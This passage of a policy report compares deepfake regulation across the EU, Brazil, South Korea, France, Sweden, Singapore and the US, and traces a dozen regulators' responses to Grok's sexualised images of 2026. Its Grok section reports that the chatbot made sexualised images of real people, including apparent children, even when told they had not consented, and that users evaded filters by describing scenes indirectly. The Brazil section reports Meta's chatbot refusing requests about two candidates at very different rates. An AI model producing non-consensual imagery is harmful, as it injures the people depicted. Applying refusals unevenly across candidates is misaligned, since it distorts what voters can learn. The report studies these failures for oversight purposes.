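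The Commission's estimate of 53 staff looks small for that job. It was made for the original proposal and included staff for a scheme to test new AI systems under supervision. Germany created more than 40 posts for one country's share of the work, and Ofcom has about 450 people working on online safety. These teams have different duties, so the comparison is rough, but the AI Office is unlikely to be able to pursue many companies at once.

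Most sexual deepfakes also appear on sites that central enforcement does not cover. The 200 sites that Shultz and colleagues searched for images of MEPs are small, and many operate from outside the EU. The DSA's duty to assess risks does not apply to these sites, so they have to respond only when someone reports an image. Shultz and colleagues find the same weakness in data protection law, which relies on complaints from victims and whose requirement that foreign companies appoint an EU representative can rarely be enforced.

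The new ban may also miss the gateway pages that link politicians' portraits to nudify tools, because their operators do not necessarily supply or use an AI system. Shultz and colleagues recommended that the ban cover these pages, but the final text has no provision on them. A national authority that found the operator could still treat the page as advertising for an illegal product or as unlawful use of personal data.

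The Commission judges a company's systems and does not decide individual cases, so a victim who wants one image removed reports it to the platform. If the platform refuses, she can complain to it or go to a certified dispute settlement body under Article 21 of the DSA. Unlike a British victim, she can get an independent opinion without a lawsuit. But the platform does not have to follow the opinion, which can take up to 90 days, and the smallest platforms are exempt. The DSA also sets no 48-hour deadline for removal.

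The Commission and national authorities are therefore better at different tasks. The Commission can make a large network fix a reporting system that fails thousands of people. A national authority whose staff speak the victim's language and can work with local police is better placed to deal with one nudify app spreading through schools. The EU has divided the tasks roughly this way, but some national authorities were equipped later than the Commission.

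### Foreign political pressure

Because the Commission enforces the DSA against the largest American platforms, it also draws objections from the American government. The Commission imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, on X in late 2025 after a two-year investigation. It found, among other breaches, that X's blue checkmarks were a deceptive design that could expose users to scams. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

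On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that an American official accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to companies outside its jurisdiction. The Justice Department warned that the fine could have significant consequences for other American companies. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a sovereign right to legislate to protect citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence.

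An intervention in court is a legitimate way to argue about jurisdiction, and judges will decide the case on the law. Trade negotiations pose a greater risk, because the Commission also conducts these for the EU, including over American tariffs, and officials could come under pressure to delay a case against an American platform in return for better terms. The spokesman denied that the X case would affect wider relations.

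Moving these cases back to national regulators would not necessarily help. The DSA requires national coordinators to be independent, and they do not negotiate tariffs. But Ireland, which would handle many of the cases, depends heavily on American technology companies for jobs and tax. A single member state would probably find it harder to resist pressure from Washington than a body that acts for all 27.

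The Commission has continued to act, issuing its finding against Meta ten weeks after the Justice Department's application and making its requests to Apple, Google and Meta the day before that finding. These cases are reassuring, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether officials quietly decided not to open other investigations. The AI Act's four-month rule offers a partial check, because the AI Office must give a national authority its reasons for refusing a request. The amendments do not require the Office to publish those reasons, so outsiders will learn them only if the national authority discloses them.

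## Election deepfakes and foreign disinformation

The American objections to the X fine concerned a company's business, but when a deepfake shows a candidate, the government that appoints or funds the regulator may gain or lose from a removal order. The video may also be lawful satire, and the law often protects false claims about politicians.

A fine imposed after polling day comes too late to help voters. A court can annul the result, as Romania's constitutional court did in December 2024 after intelligence reports of a covert TikTok campaign for one candidate. But annulment also cancels the votes of people the campaign never influenced.

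Countries have divided the work in four ways.

| Design | Example | Main powers | Link to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election authority orders removal | Brazil's electoral court; South Korea's election commission | Removal, fines, referral for prosecution | Mostly judges in Brazil; president, parliament and chief justice each choose a third of South Korea's commission |
| Specialised body detects foreign operations | France's VIGINUM; Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency | Analysis, warnings, training | Part of the executive |
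| Ministers direct corrections | Singapore | Correction notices, blocking | Ministers decide, except during elections |
| Split responsibility | United States | Each agency applies its own law | Varies by agency |

### Brazil: a court that writes the rules and judges the cases

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs national elections, writes the campaign rules and hears complaints about them. In Article 9-C of those rules, the TSE (2026) forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person agreed, and it covers dead and fictitious people.

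For the 2026 general election, the court added a quiet period. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously banned posts with modified content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. A specialist told Correio Braziliense (2026) that a forged video can reach millions of people within minutes, while court orders and official denials take longer. During the quiet period, a platform that knows a new election video is synthetic does not have to decide whether it is also misleading.

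Outside that period, campaigns must label AI material. According to The Rio Times, candidates can lose their candidacy over a deepfake, and platforms share liability if they fail to remove illegal content. The article also reports legal experts' complaints that the fines are too low, private messaging apps are in a grey zone, and the burden falls on social media companies rather than AI developers.

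#### What counts as a deepfake

The court settled the meaning of its deepfake ban only after the campaign had begun. At the convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president, his party showed an AI-generated video of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing him. A left-wing federation asked the court to act. The judges first discussed deepfakes on 18 August, behind closed doors and without an official statement (Richter, *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*, 2026). More than 50 other cases depended on the ruling, including cases over videos that simulated political endorsements and reports of polls that never took place (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*, 2026).

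On 1 September, 33 days before the first round, the court refused the federation's request by four votes to three. Under the court's test, as reported in Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording. The court also voted five to two to apply the ban only to electoral propaganda.

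The realism test protects cartoons and obvious parody. This matters because most AI content that gained traction in the 2024 local elections was satirical and easy to identify, according to a Getulio Vargas Foundation study cited by The Brazilian Report. The propaganda test is riskier because a fake video of an official announcing that voting machines had failed might not promote any candidate. The court would then need to rely on its other powers over false claims about the election.

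#### Cases and response times

The number of disputes rose sharply in 2026, on several measures.

| Measure | 2026 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on disinformation and digital advertising in all electoral courts, to 1 October | 9,571 (11.4% of all cases) | About 3,400 (4.1%) |
| Technology cases in the presidential race, to 21 October | 804 | 325 |

The first row comes from Spagnuolo's *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (2026), which notes that most of these cases concern irregular advertising online, including on social media. The second comes from Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). Deepfakes are a small part of both. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports a study that found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020. The public sent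 16,775 reports to the TSE's disinformation alert system between 16 August and the week before the run-off, according to PB Agora's *Aprenda como denunciar desinformação eleitoral ao TSE* (2026).

All these figures count complaints and rulings, so they do not show how long a fake stayed online before a judge acted.

The slowest cases end far too late to protect voters. In May 2026 the TSE (2026) rejected an appeal over a deepfake in the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, a case in which it had already overturned a regional court and imposed a fine. Meio News reports that the court had admitted 12 investigations into abuse of power in the presidential race, which could remove a winner from office. Lawyers close to the campaigns expect judgments nearer the 2030 election.

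#### The order against Meta

Lula's coalition accused Meta of restricting the reach of his posts and favouring Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign (Richter, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*). On 15 October, ten days before the run-off, a judge at Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) gave Meta 24 hours to investigate 255 Instagram profiles suspected of using AI to promote Bolsonaro and attack Lula, with a fine of R$500,000 for each day it failed to comply (Meio News, 2026, *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta apurar 255 perfis de IA*).

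TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) records the outcome of the full order, which contained 17 instructions. Meta checked the AI labels on 1,204 posts as instructed. It finished its inquiry into the 255 profiles after the deadline, and did not prove that it had fixed its labelling system. It never sent the progress report due within 48 hours, and its consolidated report arrived after the run-off. Meta's data showed that its chatbot refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before Meta corrected it.

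On 10 November, 16 days after the run-off, the court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million. It found no proof that the company had meant to help either side, and said the fast procedure left no room for expert evidence. An election court can therefore order a platform to treat candidates equally, but it is poorly equipped to check compliance. A regulator with engineers and a right to inspect Meta's systems before the campaign would have had a better chance of doing that.

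Volunteers and journalists found other failures on polling day, 4 October. Brasil de Fato's *Big techs descumprem regras eleitorais no dia da votação, diz estudo* (2026) reports a study that found platforms still carried political adverts and recommended candidates' posts. Melo's *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (2026) reports that some scam adverts imitated the electoral court and told people they could vote online.

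#### Can the court be trusted with this power?

The court is independent of the government, but presidents choose many of its members. Four judges allowed the video of Jair Bolsonaro. He had appointed two of them, Kassio Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, to the Supreme Court, but Lula had appointed a third, Dias Toffoli, so the judges did not simply vote according to who had appointed them.

In the same month as the closed-door meeting, Mendonça ordered the removal of a deepfake that showed Flávio Bolsonaro with the banker Daniel Vorcaro. An account called "Brasil Sátira do Poder" had posted it, according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), an AI-written summary. A judge can distinguish a video that invents a meeting from one in which a party presents its own former leader, but supporters of the losing side will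 notice that Flávio Bolsonaro benefited from both decisions.

Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free expression group, warns of risks in the court's rules on reversing the burden of proof for synthetic content. Under such rules, someone who posts a real but embarrassing recording could have to prove that it is real. The court now publishes its disinformation rulings in a searchable collection (TSE, 2026), which makes some of its work easier to check. Removals without an order are harder to follow. Maia (2026) reports in *Sem citar ‘Exército do Lula’, TSE diz que não determinou derrubada* that in October the court had to deny ordering the closure of a WhatsApp channel.

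### South Korea: an election commission that searches for deepfakes

In South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's team openly used an AI version of him to answer voters' questions. Since January 2024, election law has banned realistic campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, whether they are favorable or unfavorable to a candidate. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it.

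National Election Commission staff search for deepfakes by eye and with detection software, without waiting for candidates to complain, then ask the site or platform to delete them. The company must act without delay, and either the company or the person who posted the item can object to the commission within three days. This process is faster than a lawsuit, but the commission that requested the removal is also the first to hear the objection.

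The commission counted 388 illegal deepfakes before the April 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. AI tools improved between the two elections and the commission got better at searching, so the rise is a poor measure of how many more deepfakes voters saw. The fixed 90-day rule made so many requests feasible because staff did not have to judge whether each video was false or harmful, but it also meant that they removed harmless material.

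South Korea illustrates why an election body needs protection from the government. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to the National Election Commission's offices, citing claims of election fraud. The commission survived because parliament voted down the decree within hours. Yoon could not lawfully have replaced the whole commission, because the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of its nine members.

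### France and Sweden: detection without removal

France created VIGINUM in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. It is part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. Its analysts can study an operation only if a foreign actor is involved, which excludes campaigns by French activists, however false. The operation must also spread plainly false or misleading content artificially and on a large scale, and it must be capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests.

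VIGINUM collects public posts, looks for signs of coordination such as accounts that publish the same text at the same time, and passes its findings to the government. It also publishes reports, including one in May 2025 that described 77 operations by Storm-1516, a Russian network that stages fake interviews and uses AI to produce images and video. The report gave journalists and other governments technical evidence they could check. An ethics and scientific committee, led by a senior administrative judge, oversees VIGINUM's work.

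VIGINUM has no authority to delete anything, and a platform that receives its findings can ignore them unless another law applies. A separate French law of 2018 lets a judge order an end to the mass, artificial spread of false claims in the three months before a national vote, and the judge must decide within 48 hours. In 2019 two opposition politicians used this law against a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had said that protesters attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused because it found that the tweet, though exaggerated, was about real events and bots had not spread it.

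That case is a useful test of the French arrangement because a judge outside the government quickly decided a challenge to a minister's own statement. The law's narrow conditions protect political speech but make the law almost useless against a single convincing deepfake that ordinary people share because they believe it.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, works mainly on preparation. It trains municipalities and journalists, studies foreign campaigns and advises other agencies. In its first months it responded to a false claim, spread partly from abroad, that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency and other authorities publicly explained how child protection law works, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many people this persuaded.

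The agency must leave domestic opinion alone, so the two countries have the same gap. Analysts often cannot tell at first whether a fake comes from abroad, and a Swedish voter may sincerely share a Russian forgery. The agency's warning may come after the vote if it waits for proof of origin, but if it acts early, it may describe a citizen's opinion as foreign propaganda.

### Singapore: ministers and a returning officer

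Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister order a correction to a false statement of fact online if the minister thinks action is in the public interest. The usual order requires the person or platform to add a notice that links to the government's version of the facts. The original post stays up, so readers can compare the two. Stronger orders can require deletion or block access.

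Corrections are fast and remove less speech than deletions, but the minister who judges a statement false may also be its target. Opposition politicians and critics of the government received several of the first orders. During an election, senior officials take over the ministers' powers, but the ministers choose those officials in advance.

The opposition Singapore Democratic Party received correction orders in December 2019 over posts about employment. It had to appeal to the minister before going to the courts. The High Court ruled against it in February 2020, but the Court of Appeal partly reversed the orders in October 2021, 15 months after the July 2020 general election.

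A second law, passed in October 2024, bans publishing realistic AI-generated or altered election advertising that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do. The ban runs from the calling of an election to the close of polls. A candidate can ask the Returning Officer, who runs the election, to act, and must declare that the depiction is false. Lying in that declaration is an offence. The officer can then order the content removed, and a social media company that refuses can be fined up to S$1 million.

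This law is harder to abuse than the ministers' powers because it covers only what a candidate said or did, which the candidate usually knows, and not whether a policy claim is true. But the Returning Officer is a public servant appointed by the prime minister, and the Elections Department is part of the prime minister's office. An opposition candidate must therefore trust an official of a government led by an opponent. A judge on call during the short campaign could decide the same question without this conflict of interest.

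Singapore also uses separate powers against foreign actors. During the 2025 general election campaign, the authorities ordered Meta to block posts by several foreigners, including Malaysian politicians, who had commented on how Singaporeans should vote. The posts were openly signed opinions, which shows that a law against foreign interference can be used to remove sincere speech as well as deception.

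### The United States: many laws and no single answer

#### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for November, although they could vote in both elections. The caller ID displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

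The political consultant Steve Kramer had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. New Hampshire's attorney general traced them to a Texas company within about two weeks. Biden still won the primary as a write-in candidate.

Federal and state authorities then acted separately. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI-generated voices. In August Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false caller ID with intent to cause harm. Kramer said he would not pay.

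New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, a serious crime, and with impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, he admitted arranging the call and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyer argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved its date, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. The jury acquitted Kramer of all charges.

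The two outcomes differ partly because the FCC had to prove facts about a phone number, while the prosecutors had to persuade a jury that a strange call in an unusual primary was an attempt to stop people from voting. The FCC could also act only because Kramer used phone calls, and it would have had no power over him if he had posted the same recording on social media.

#### The Federal Election Commission declines

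The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2023 to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign adverts. In September 2024 the FEC declined and instead issued an interpretation saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses.

That ban covers candidates, and their staff or agents, who pretend to speak for an opponent in a damaging way. It does not cover private citizens or foreign governments that do the same, except in fraudulent fundraising. The commissioners had a reasonable argument that an agency cannot widen a law by regulation, so Congress would have to close the gap. In spring 2025 the FEC also lost the quorum of four commissioners that it needs to open investigations or impose fines.

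#### Closing the foreign-influence units

Until 2025, several federal bodies watched for foreign deception and warned the public. The Trump administration closed or cut back four of them within seven months.

| Unit | What it did | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and briefed platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February |
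| Election disinformation staff at the cybersecurity agency CISA | Helped state and local election officials | The agency put them on leave in February |
| State Department's office on foreign information manipulation | Exposed foreign campaigns abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined the intelligence agencies' findings | Intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard announced its closure in August |

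Officials said that such units had helped censor Americans or duplicated other work. The censorship complaint was about the government's contacts with platforms. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat an agency's warning about a post as an order, even if the agency has no legal power over the post.

In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. County officials said within hours that the ballots were fake, and the next day the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office publicly blamed Russian actors. Nobody ordered a platform to remove the video, and the warning protected Trump's voters from a false reason to distrust the count.

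#### State laws in the 2026 midterms

No federal rule covered deceptive campaign videos in the November 2026 midterm elections, so regulation depended mainly on state law. By the end of 2025, 28 states had passed laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. Most require a label on the material or let the candidate shown ask a court to stop it. Others ban some deepfakes close to the vote, such as within 30 days in Texas and 90 days in Minnesota. A candidate in a state with no such law must rely on defamation law, which is slow, or on the platform's own policy.

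Courts have limited what states can do about election deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws. The judge held that Section 230 barred the first, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes, and that the second, which restricted the people who distributed them, violated the First Amendment. X sued to overturn Minnesota's law the same year. Requiring labels on a campaign's own adverts is the legally safest kind of state rule, but it does little about foreign forgeries.

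State officials can quickly rebut a false video about their own ballots, as Bucks County did, but they have no intelligence service to tell them who made it. After the closures, they had to rely on private researchers and whatever the remaining federal agencies chose to share.

### The case for a body with no power over content

A detection body's mistakes are easier to correct than wrongful removals. If VIGINUM wrongly blames Russia for a video, the video stays online and its maker can object in public. An official who wrongly deletes a real recording the day before a vote keeps true information from voters, and no appeal will finish in time. A body that cannot delete posts is also less useful to a government that wants to silence its opponents.

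This design suits foreign operations particularly well, since their organisers can repost whatever a platform removes. Explaining how the network works can help people recognise its next forgery. Publicising a fake can also give it a larger audience, so the body has to wait until the fake is spreading before naming it.

The body can still favour the government by what it chooses to publish. A prime minister's office has more interest in exposing a foreign campaign against the prime minister than in exposing one that helps. In Canada, five senior civil servants decide whether to warn the public during an election. They made no announcement in 2019 or 2021, though a public inquiry later found that foreign states had tried to interfere in both elections. The threshold for an announcement was a threat to the country's ability to hold a free and fair election, which a campaign against a few candidates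 did not meet.

A lower threshold and a fixed deadline would reduce this discretion. The body could be required to brief all the main parties on the same day as ministers, and to publish its evidence within 48 hours unless an independent judge agrees to a delay. An on-call judge would handle domestic deepfakes of candidates under a narrow law like Singapore's, and any appeal would be decided before polling day. The detection body could give that judge technical evidence about whether a recording is genuine. Brazil's fast procedure lacked such evidence in the Meta case.

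Such a body also needs protection from closure. Congress had provided for the Foreign Malign Influence Center in law, but it was closed anyway. A new government would find it harder to shut down a body that answers to the legislature and has a budget fixed beyond the next election.

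## One event under many regulators: the Grok images of 2026

The agencies compared so far mostly handled different cases, so differences in their results may come from the cases rather than the design. The Grok images allow a fairer comparison, because one company's product caused the same harm in many countries within a few weeks. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok, the chatbot of its parent company xAI. Users replied to a woman's photograph and told Grok to put her in a bikini or undress her further. The Grok account posted the result publicly, often directly below the original. Some of the people in the images were children.

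### How many images there were

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms, made an early estimate from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. These percentages do not give the total number of such images. They also do not show how many of the people had consented, since some users edit pictures of themselves and some images show people who do not exist.

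The highest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. They classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images. Their definition included people in underwear or swimwear.

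The same sample contained 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, so the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the count is small, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages could move it further.

The New York Times gave a lower figure of 1.8 million, or 41% of the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. It counted only sexualised images of women and covered a shorter period. Both totals leave out images made privately in the separate Grok app. Neither is broken down by country, so a regulator could not tell how many victims lived in its own.

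### Twelve responses

Four metrics help to compare the responses. Three count the days from 25 December 2025, the first day in AI Forensics' sample, to an authority's first contact with the company, its first binding measure and its final decision. A binding measure is one that the company must obey or that takes effect without its consent, such as a demand for records, a search or a block on the service. A final decision states whether the company broke the law. The fourth metric, the share of the conduct covered, is the proportion of the event's separate parts that an authority had the power to deal with.

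The table gives the day number in brackets after each binding measure. Except for Ofcom, the last column gives the latest step with a known date, and the authority may have taken further steps since.

| Authority | Legal basis | Opened in 2026 | First binding measure | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | 12 January | Demands for information, week of 19 January (25 to 29) | Case open on 2 December |
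| ICO | UK data protection law | 3 February | None announced | Investigating X and xAI (February) |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | Order to keep documents, 8 January (14) | Formal proceedings under way (February) |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | 17 February | None announced | Inquiry under way (February) |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | January, within an older case on X | Search of X's Paris offices, 3 February (40) | Summons for Elon Musk to an interview in April |
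| eSafety, Australia | Online Safety Act 2021 | Early January | None announced | Questions to X; assessment of complaints (January) |
| Indian IT ministry | Information Technology Act 2000 | 2 January | Notice with a 72-hour deadline, 2 January (8) | X blocked posts and removed accounts (January) |
| Brazilian data protection and consumer authorities, with federal prosecutors | Data protection and consumer law | 20 January, by joint recommendation | Order to stop the images, February (about 48) | Order issued, with a threat of fines (February) |
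| Indonesian communications ministry | Rules for online service providers | 10 January | Block on Grok, 10 January (16) | Block lifted on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysian communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 3 January | Block on Grok, 11 January (17) | Block lifted, 23 January |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law | 15 January | None; the commissioner cannot issue orders | Preliminary findings against xAI (June) |
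| California attorney general | State consumer and deepfake law | 14 January | None; a letter on 16 January demanded a halt | Investigation under way (February) |

No authority in the table is known to have reached a final decision on whether X or xAI broke the law, so the authorities differ in what they did first.

Indonesia and Malaysia used the strongest measure. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that both blocked Grok on the weekend before Ofcom opened its case. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) reports that Malaysia's restriction was taking effect nationwide on 12 January. A block gives immediate protection from users inside the country, but it ends every lawful use of the chatbot there and does not stop a user abroad from generating undressed images of an Indonesian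 woman. Both governments lifted their blocks within about three weeks after X gave assurances, and then depended on the company to keep its word.

India's IT ministry moved faster still, giving X 72 hours to report what action the company had taken, and X risked losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok* cites Indian press reports that X blocked about 3,500 posts, removed more than 600 accounts and "accepted its mistake". But the ministry is part of the government and can use similar powers against political posts. X had already challenged the government's wider system of removal orders in court and lost in 2025.

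French officials called the images "manifestly illegal", BABL AI reports, and referred them to Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content. Because prosecutors treated the matter as a crime, they could search X's offices and seek to question its owner. Ofcom and the European Commission did neither. But prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than regulators, which usually takes longer.

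Canada's commissioner has the weakest powers in the table but was the first of these authorities known to publish findings on the substance of the case. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that the preliminary findings, published by mid-June, were that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the start, and that the commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. If xAI rejects the final recommendations, the commissioner will have to ask a court to enforce them.

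Australia's eSafety is the only agency in the table set up to order the removal of one person's image, but it said in early January that it had received only a small number of reports. A scheme that relies on complaints can help a woman who knows about it, but it had little effect on a tool that was making millions of sexualised images.

### The British case step by step

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January, day 11 of the count, and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X and xAI answered by the deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). It is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, took appropriate steps to prevent UK users from seeing intimate images and child abuse images, and removed illegal content quickly.

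The first binding measure came the following week, when Ofcom sent X demands for information. In mid-February, Ofcom announced its own test. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom's researchers planned to examine X and the Grok account on X during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

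Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists only one step by Ofcom in the eight months between the audit notice and October, the commitments X gave in May on hate and terrorist content. Those commitments did not settle the Grok investigation, which Ofcom (2026) said at the time was continuing.

On 14 October, 275 days after opening the case, Ofcom narrowed it but still had not issued the provisional decision that must come before a final one. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without a completed age check could reach pornography on X. X changed its systems as soon as Ofcom raised this, and Ofcom set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content without deciding whether X had breached them. The case still covers illegal content, including sexual images of children. Ofcom listed it as open on 2 December, 324 days after it began, and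 aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

Reuters journalists tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised images when users said the person had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) credits this finding to Reuters, but some news coverage could give the impression that it came from Ofcom. Ofcom's October case summary contains no such result, and gives no findings from its audit on whether Grok still makes these images. Audit findings on this question would be the most useful evidence for other regulators.

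### What changed Grok, and who caused it

X and xAI restricted Grok's image features twice while most authorities were still opening their cases. Around 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account, and the New York Times found that the number of images fell sharply. Late on 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all users. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) links this second change to concerns among regulators around the world.

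By 14 January, only India, the European Commission, Indonesia and Malaysia had taken binding measures. Ofcom's demands for information, the Paris search and the Brazilian order came later, so they cannot have caused the January changes, although X may have expected something like them. Ofcom had opened its case on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Ministers, journalists and victims were also pressing X throughout those two weeks. Because these pressures overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed.

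The law in each country probably influenced X's decision to make the change, along with bad publicity. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the change involved geo-blocking, in which a service treats users differently depending on where they are. Publicity about Grok was worldwide, so if it had been the only reason, X could have applied the change everywhere.

The change was also incomplete. Taylor Wessing adds that it reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the assistant built into X, and that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. LBC describes a test in which Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of clothed women to Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, and asked it to show them in bikinis. The tool made short videos of the women undressing.

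In a larger test, Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs had not consented or were vulnerable. Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, a fall that could be chance with so few requests. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request, so a safeguard was technically possible.

Some results have a clearer cause. X reported its removals in India to the ministry that had demanded them, and the governments of Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok. In Britain, Ofcom's best-documented success in its investigation is the repair to X's age checks, which X made when Ofcom pointed out the fault. But Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case.

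Users with a UK internet address can no longer view, make or share pornography through the Grok app, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*. The block removes the need for age checks, the one duty that Ofcom could enforce there. It may also help the women in the images indirectly, since it should stop some fake nudes. It does not cover a fake image of a colleague in a bikini if that image is not pornographic, and Punto Informatico points out that users can get round it with a virtual private network.

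Publicity still had an effect after the first wave. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, many of them of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported the findings in Britain. InternetUA reported that users avoided the filters by describing a scene indirectly instead of asking for nudity. After WIRED asked about the images, some disappeared, and X deleted some posts. Journalists can get individual images removed this way, but only the ones they find.

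Private claims add to the pressure from regulators. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. A judge could grant her an order against xAI, which Ofcom's case on illegal images does not cover. InternetUA reports that SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok. That is several times what the European Commission fined X in 2025 over other matters.

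Regulators could use a common test to see how much each of them influences Grok. Each would send the same set of requests, using photographs of consenting adult volunteers, from its own country on the same day each month. If Grok began to refuse the requests in Britain after a British measure and still accepted them elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the measure worked. Ofcom already has the accounts, the devices and a legal defence for its staff. Other regulators would first need to check that their criminal law allows the test.

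### Duplicate work or different parts

The event had four parts, and the British and European authorities divided them as follows.

| Part of the event | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public replies on X | Ofcom; ICO | European Commission; Irish Data Protection Commission |
| Spread and removal of the images on X | Ofcom | European Commission |
| Images made in the separate Grok app | ICO; Ofcom only for age checks | Data protection authorities; AI Office, since the nudify ban of 2 December |
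| Users who requested or posted the images | Police | National police, where national law has an offence |

On illegal images, Ofcom and the ICO each cover two of the four parts, and the police cover one. Together they cover all four, overlapping only on Grok's public replies. Without the ICO, no British regulator would be examining how the separate app makes these images. This count treats the four parts as equally important, but if most of the images appeared on X, most of the harm falls within Ofcom's two parts. Neither large estimate includes the app, so nobody knows how the images divide between X and the app.

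The two investigations partly overlap, but Ofcom is looking at illegal content and the ICO (2026) at personal data. *X marks the spot*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the ICO's investigation arguably the more straightforward of the two. The ICO can also fine a company up to 4% of annual worldwide turnover, so xAI still risks a serious penalty.

Ofcom's and the ICO's investigations overlap more in evidence than in law, because both need to know how Grok's safeguards worked, what the company knew and when it changed the safeguards. The ICO describes close contact with Ofcom through the DRCF, and the two published their updates on the same day in February. This is useful coordination on timing and roles, but neither has said whether X had to answer the same questions twice, which would indicate duplicated work.

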